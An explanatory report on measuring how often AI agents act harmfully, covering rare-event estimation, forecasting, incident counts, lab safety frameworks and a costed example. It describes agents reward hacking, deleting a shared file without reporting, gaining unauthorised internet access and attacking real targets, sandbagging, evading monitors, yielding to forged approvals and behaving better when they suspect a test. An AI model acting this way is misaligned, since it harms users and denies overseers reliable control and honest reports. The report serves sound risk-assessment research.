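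In this example the testers already knew what to corrupt. Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested methods that search for the trigger automatically. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token after a string of random ones. Its probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

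They also tried a method that doesn't have to find a trigger. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

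In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and found that importance sampling often failed to find any trigger for the rarest tokens, and so estimated zero. The recombining method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If there are six stages, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage get past it, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, but testers only have to measure probabilities of one in ten. In their version, each stage brings the model's internal activity closer to producing the rare token. The estimates were less biased than those of the recombining method, but their accuracy varied more from token to token.

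The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombining method did better because it usually overestimated. That is a reason to prefer it for a conservative bound, though any particular estimate could still be too low.

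These methods are still far from measuring how often an agent acts harmfully. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world, not single tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study by Angell and colleagues that goes further, estimating the chance of a whole harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The method steers the model's internal activity towards unsafe replies, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

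The correction becomes unreliable over a long session because the weights multiply. If steering makes each of 1,000 steps 1% more likely, it makes the whole session about 21,000 times as likely. Other sessions will have very different weights, so a few sessions may determine the entire estimate.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Testers can also use the near misses in an ordinary test to forecast behaviour at a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines each query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe reply in testing may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one.

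Small probabilities add up in large deployments, but much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad they will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
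4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods larger than any on record. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Between the two, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If −ln p keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10%, and the worst in 100,000 about 32%. A test of 1,000 queries might well produce no harmful replies and still support this forecast.

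Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, or 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Its forecasts are therefore useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but not as conservative bounds on the risk.

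The method also depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort the whole line. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Applying it to agents would take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate an elicitation probability directly from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, but testers who want to know how often an agent deletes a log would have to rerun entire sessions many times.

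### What published rates are shares of

Gray Swan, an AI-testing company, publishes the broadest recent comparison of agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and states that the scenarios use 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

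The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so the tracker is good evidence that some models cheat much more than others in these scenarios, but weaker evidence of how often any of them will cheat in real work. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose tasks were all like that one should expect the agent to cheat in 20% of runs.

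Cawley (2026) presents the results under a quoted title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which links them to higher stakes. The link is plausible, since an agent that ignores limits when little depends on them may ignore others too. But the 0.8% isn't an upper bound for work on a live database, where incentives and precautions may differ.

Some collections of incidents can't be used to estimate a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports from users, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. This share of reports can't be converted into a share of sessions, because nobody knows how many sessions the users ran in total. People are also more likely to post about a wiped database than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

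Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents of unauthorised access, involving six runs. Mowshowitz wrote that the AI had open, unintended internet access 141,006 times, but this denominator counts the runs in which it could have obtained access.

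Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. However, four of the six came from the same evaluation and attacked the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Counting those four as one incident, for a total of three, is safer than treating all six as independent. The rule for small counts then gives an upper bound of 7.8/141,006, or about one incident in 18,000 runs, for runs like these.

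That bound assumes that the review found every incident, but the AI agent Anthropic used to look for relevant transcripts missed some. In August, staff preparing material for METR found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident and brought the total to seven runs. In Anthropic's wider search, a first filter passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for closer reading, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

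Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's rate is about 19,000 times the one in 23,500 found in the first review. Both rates can be right, because few of the reviewed runs are likely to have combined an impossible task with an open internet connection. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, which it would need to know to turn the 82% into a real-world rate. It also warns that the exercise's rates are probably inflated, because the AI system running it was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

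### When a rate carries over

A rate measured in tests holds in real use if the agent meets the same mix of situations and nothing that affects its behaviour has changed. The most direct way to match that mix is to replay real work, as OpenAI did with its coding sessions, which avoids guessing what users will ask for. But once the agent issues a command that the original agent didn't, the recorded replies no longer fit, and another model has to simulate the replies from then on.

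Anthropic's replays of its incident transcripts show how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran that model from the same point in the transcript, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result was probably luck rather than a trait of the newer model. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time.

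These percentages aren't rates for real use either. They describe only the point in one attack where the original model had backed off. A model that takes over there also continues from another model's actions, and may behave differently from one that reached the same point by itself.

A measured rate can stop being useful when the agent changes. In Qu and colleagues' tests, how often a model overstepped varied 25-fold depending on the software around it. New versions can also be worse than old ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 0.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Finding out would require running both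 versions on both tests.

Agents in real use may also influence one another, which tests of single agents can't show. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of other agents' answers, where 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

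In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company measured a rate of 2% on isolated agents and then deployed them so that half had a cheating neighbour, it should expect a rate closer to 23%. It could avoid this mistake by testing agents in the groups it plans to deploy, but each group would count as one cluster, so the company would need many groups to get a useful bound.

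### When the agent makes the test different

An erratic agent may behave differently in real use because its tests were unrepresentative, and testers can fix that by making the tests more like real work. A strategic agent behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, so no matter how many runs testers collect without a harmful action, they can bound only how often it takes such actions in tests.

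Suppose an agent that conceals its aims recognises 99.9% of tests. If it takes no harmful action in 10,000 test runs, it mistook only about ten of them for real use. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a harmful action are compatible with a harmful-action rate of up to 26% when the agent thinks its actions are real. Testers who knew the 99.9% figure could correct for it, but the agent may also conceal when it suspects a test.

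Extrapolation fails for a different reason. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the probability of harm rises fairly smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones, so that the ten highest probabilities in a test can be used to predict still higher ones. A strategic agent's probability of harm might be almost zero for every test query and almost one for a convincing opportunity to do harm. The ten highest probabilities would then show no sign of the jump. An erratic agent with a rare, innocent trigger could produce the same pattern, so smooth scaling isn't guaranteed for that kind of agent either.

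Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for an agent that behaves well only in training. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic act on inputs drawn from it. They would need a very strict definition of catastrophe, because such a distribution includes many bizarre inputs that could lead even a harmless model to cause harm by accident.

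Importance sampling would help only if the search could find the inputs that lead the agent to act harmfully. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the outputs as random. For this reason, they remain interested in methods that use a model's internal activity, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments. Those methods would have to improve enormously before anyone could use them on an agent.

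A company can also measure what happens in real use by reviewing a random sample of the agent's sessions afterwards. The agent can't behave differently in the sampled sessions if it can't tell which ones they will be. Suppose the company reviews 10,000 of its 100 million sessions, and its reviewers recognise any harm in them. If an erratic agent deleted 30,000 logs across the 100 million sessions, the sample would include about three of the deletions. If a strategic agent acted only once, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sample included that session, and even then the company would find the harm only after it had happened.

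## Which assumption makes a risk assessment easier to carry out

A company that can't catch a strategic agent by sampling its sessions can still test whether the agent would succeed if it tried to cause harm. Testers can tell the agent to attempt some harm and watch what happens, but they can't make it reveal its motives. Under each of the four assumptions, an assessor has to answer a different question, and the questions differ in the evidence required, the resources needed to gather it, and whether any result could prove the assessor wrong.

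### Arguing that an agent can't, or that it won't

An assessor who argues from inability claims that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. METR argued this way when it concluded that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. An assessor who argues from propensity accepts that the model could cause the harm, but claims that it is very unlikely to try.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, shows how the first kind works. For a model to hide dangerous abilities from its testers, four things must happen:

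1. The model recognises the test.
2. It decides that underperforming would serve its aims.
3. It manages to underperform on the right questions.
4. Monitoring fails to catch it.

If any step is very unlikely, so is the whole sequence. When Meta told Muse Spark to underperform and the model knew about the monitor, a simple monitor caught it more than 90% of the time. If the same holds when a model underperforms on its own initiative, it has less than a 10% chance of success even if it is certain to try. The assessor then doesn't need to estimate the probability of step 2, which depends on motive. Meta concedes, however, that a sufficiently capable model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

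An argument from inability also depends on the safeguards in place during the test. *SHADE-Arena* gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the newer model completed both in 45.2% of runs without a monitor and in 6.8% when a monitor read its reasoning. The lower figure is reassuring only if such a monitor is running and the model's reasoning remains informative.

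As models improve, developers have to rely more on evidence about a model's propensity to cause harm. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of hard programming tasks, below the roughly 50% that Meta treats as a warning sign. Muse Spark 1.1 exceeded that level, solving 24 of the 42 tasks (57%) at least once. The average situational awareness score also rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. In simulated offices where only a harmful act could protect the model's goal or stop its replacement, the rate of harmful acts fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta rated the risk of losing control "moderate or lower" for both models, but the evidence for that rating had changed.

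The newer evidence also has a weakness, because Muse Spark 1.1 acted harmfully less often when it suspected a test. It suspected one in 75% of the office runs and acted harmfully in 0.3% of those, compared with 4.1% of the rest.

### What each assumption requires

| Assumption | What the assessor must establish | Evidence | Main cost | Result that would prove the assessor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
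| Strategic adversary | The agent couldn't do the harm even if it tried | Attempts by agents that testers have told to cause it | Skilled testers, and new tests for each stronger model | An attempt that succeeds |
| Erratic agent | Harmful acts are rare enough to accept | Counts from a representative sample of work | Very large samples | More harmful acts in use than the upper bound allows |
| Overeager agent | The agent stops or asks when it reaches a limit | Ordinary tasks, with and without an obstacle | Building realistic obstacles | Frequent overstepping on blocked tasks |
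| Agent misaligned only in some contexts | No important situation triggers serious misbehaviour | A wide search, and an argument that it was wide enough | A search with no natural end | A trigger in a situation the assessor had counted as covered |

The easiest assumption to work with today is that the agent is overeager. A few hundred tasks can reveal a common problem, and developers can change the agent's instructions and run the same tasks again. But an assessor who picks this assumption for convenience will learn little about sabotage. Inability to commit sabotage was easier to show when models were weak, because a model that couldn't write a working program plainly couldn't sabotage one in secret.

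Context-dependence is the hardest to assess fully. Meta used other AI models to search for situations in which Muse Spark 1.1 would break its behavioural principles, and these auditors could go back and try another approach whenever the model refused. They ran each of 437 scenarios six times, and Meta judged each scenario by its worst run. About 19% of the scenarios contained a violation. In many of the most serious cases, the model refused several times, then gave in after accepting a fabricated approval. Meta also tried 98 deliberately unfamiliar situations and found unsound reasoning in only two.

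The search found a weakness that developers can work on, but Meta warns that the 19% isn't a rate for normal use. No one knows what share of all situations the 437 represent. CSIS concludes that no laboratory can test every context, and recommends monitoring and incident reports after release.

An assessor should also say in advance what would count as failure. On 5 August, less than a month after publishing its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta disclosed that the model had gained unauthorised internet access during a cybersecurity test and attacked a real target. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned its containment and its safeguards for internal use. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment. The attack doesn't refute Meta's rating, which concerned contributions to catastrophic outcomes, but it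 is hard to tell from the rating what kind of incident would refute it.

### What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta assume

Google DeepMind began by explicitly modelling a misaligned AI as a strategic adversary. In February 2025, it said it was addressing deceptive alignment, the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its September 2025 framework still treated the relevant warning levels as exploratory and gave no criteria for accepting the risk.

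Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level for stealth and situational awareness, based on a model's instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal). A model reaches the level if this reasoning lets it learn about its surroundings and get round basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Below the level, the company accepts this risk because the model lacks the necessary abilities. Above it, the company can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

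The framework thus starts with whether a model is able to cause harm, and later allows the assessment to rest on whether the model is inclined to. It doesn't define "very unlikely", and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, objects that the company relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

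According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), however, the company analysed about a million tasks performed by its coding agents and found that most flagged events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness. A clumsy agent could delete a database without approaching the framework's stealth level. The framework covers only the more serious risks, so other Google safeguards may deal with such an agent. The flagged events would also not include a schemer that avoided detection.

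OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts risks mainly by what a model can do, and OpenAI doesn't assume one kind of actor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level in that category. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment", and protections like these can work without a theory of the actor's motive.

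OpenAI's behavioural tests mostly check for overeagerness. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* quotes the scoring rules for three of them. In one, the agent must not retry an action that a reviewer has denied or get round the denial. In another, it must leave a tempting security hole alone. The third resembles the Hugging Face intrusion because the agent finds a message board and must not follow unauthorised instructions there.

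*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios but can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. As with Muse Spark, the argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harm became stronger, while the argument that it is unable to cause harm became weaker. The propensity results can also overstate the risk. Transformer notes AISI's caveat that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, so it might behave better on real systems than in AISI's tests. But other developers' models have wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their authority there.

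OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to extend the Preparedness Framework and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

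Meta states its assumption most openly. When it models threats to monitoring, it "conservatively" assumes that a model has misaligned objectives, then tests whether the model has the abilities and inclinations to act on them. Redwood Research credits Meta with combining its evidence into an overall assessment of loss of control, but found no substantive analysis of that risk in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1.

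### A coding agent with write access

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to change its software, run commands on live servers and write to the customer database. It expects to give the agent 20,000 tasks a month. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An assessor who assumes a strategic adversary would tell the agent to plant a hidden flaw in the payment code, then check whether the company's usual reviewers find it. If they miss 12 flaws in 200 attempts, the company can't argue that the agent is unable to get a flaw past review, and it needs to improve the review or restrict the agent's access. If they miss none, the agent could still succeed in up to 1.5% of attempts. This test would not detect an agent that openly deletes the customer database before anyone can react.

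To measure how often an erratic agent acts harmfully, the assessor would have it work through past tasks on a copy of the company's systems. After 3,000 independent replays without a harmful act, the upper bound is 0.1% of tasks, or 20 harmful acts a month. Lowering the bound to one a month would take 60,000 such replays. The replays could still mislead if the company plans to give the agent harder tasks than the past ones, which its staff did. They are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave on real tasks if it can recognise a replay.

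To test for overeagerness, the assessor could run 300 ordinary tasks twice, once normally and once with an obstacle such as an expired password or a locked file. If the agent oversteps in two of the normal runs and 45 of the runs with an obstacle, the obstacles are part of the cause. The comparison would miss harm that doesn't depend on an obstacle.

It would also help to check whether the agent noticed the danger. Meta's *SAVE-Bench* gives coding agents workspaces with hidden hazards, or vague or reckless instructions. Muse Spark 1.1 flagged the hazard in 90% of runs, and when it recognised a risk, it avoided the harmful action 98% of the time. The weaker models usually failed because they didn't spot the hazard. Better warnings would help such agents more than training in restraint.

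An assessor worried that an agent will misbehave in certain contexts would have an auditing model test it with very long sessions, forged approvals and messages from other agents. These tests might reveal that the agent deletes records whenever it reads a note that a manager has agreed. They would probably miss a situation nobody had imagined, such as a merger next year with a company whose test database has the same name as the first company's live one.

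None of these tests covers an outsider who hides instructions in a file the agent reads. In another of Meta's tests, such instructions made Muse Spark 1.1 leak a planted key in 24.2% of first attempts. The company needs a separate threat model for human attackers.

If the company can run only one set of tests at first, it should run the blocked tasks, because they are inexpensive and likely to reveal a problem it can fix. But a good result wouldn't justify giving the agent write access to the live database, where a single rare mistake or deliberate act could do most of the damage.

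### Adding the four risks together

The company could avoid choosing an assumption by giving each one a probability and adding up the expected losses:

total expected loss = sum of (probability of each assumption × expected loss if it is true)

Anthropic's August calculation has a similar form, but it splits the risk according to where misalignment appears and whether it is known. In the table, two assessors differ only in the probability they assign to a strategic adversary.

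| Assumption | Yearly loss if true | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic adversary | $10 million | 1%: $100,000 | 20%: $2 million |
| Erratic agent | $200,000 | 60%: $120,000 | 60%: $120,000 |
| Overeager agent | $500,000 | 90%: $450,000 | 90%: $450,000 |
| Misaligned only in some contexts | $1 million | 20%: $200,000 | 20%: $200,000 |
| Total | | $870,000 | $2.77 million |

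The probabilities add up to more than 100% because the assumptions can overlap. Adding the losses still works if the assessor counts each loss only once. For instance, the losses from a schemer that acts only when nobody is watching belong in the first row or the last, but not both.

The disagreement over one probability triples the total, but the two assessors would still make some of the same decisions. Suppose the company can spend $100,000 a year to keep backups out of the agent's reach and have a person approve irreversible commands. This would prevent 10% of the adversary's damage, 80% of the erratic and overeager damage, and half of the context-dependent damage. It would save $566,000 by the first assessor's figures and $756,000 by the second's, so both would pay for it.

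Monitoring for sabotage costs $300,000 and prevents half of the adversary's damage and 10% of other damage. It prevents $127,000 of expected damage by the first assessor's figures and almost $1.1 million by the second's. It pays for itself only if the probability of a strategic adversary is above about 4.5%. The company only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold, but reasonable people disagree about this. Carlsmith's estimate of 25%, for a more capable future model, is well above that threshold.

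More behavioural tests may not settle the dispute. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% chance that an agent is a schemer, a 49% chance that it is overeager and a 50% chance that it is neither. The agent then passes a set of blocked tasks that an overeager agent would pass only 10% of the time and the other two kinds would always pass. The chance that it is overeager falls to about 9%, so the result is good news overall. But the chance that it is a schemer, which is what the two assessors disagree about, nearly doubles to 1.8%.

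Evidence of inability helps in a different way, because it lowers the expected damage if the adversary exists without changing the probability that it exists. If sabotage tests and tighter access convinced both assessors that an adversary could do only $1 million of damage a year, their totals would be $780,000 and $970,000. They would still disagree as much about whether the agent is a schemer, but the second total would be only about a quarter higher than the first.
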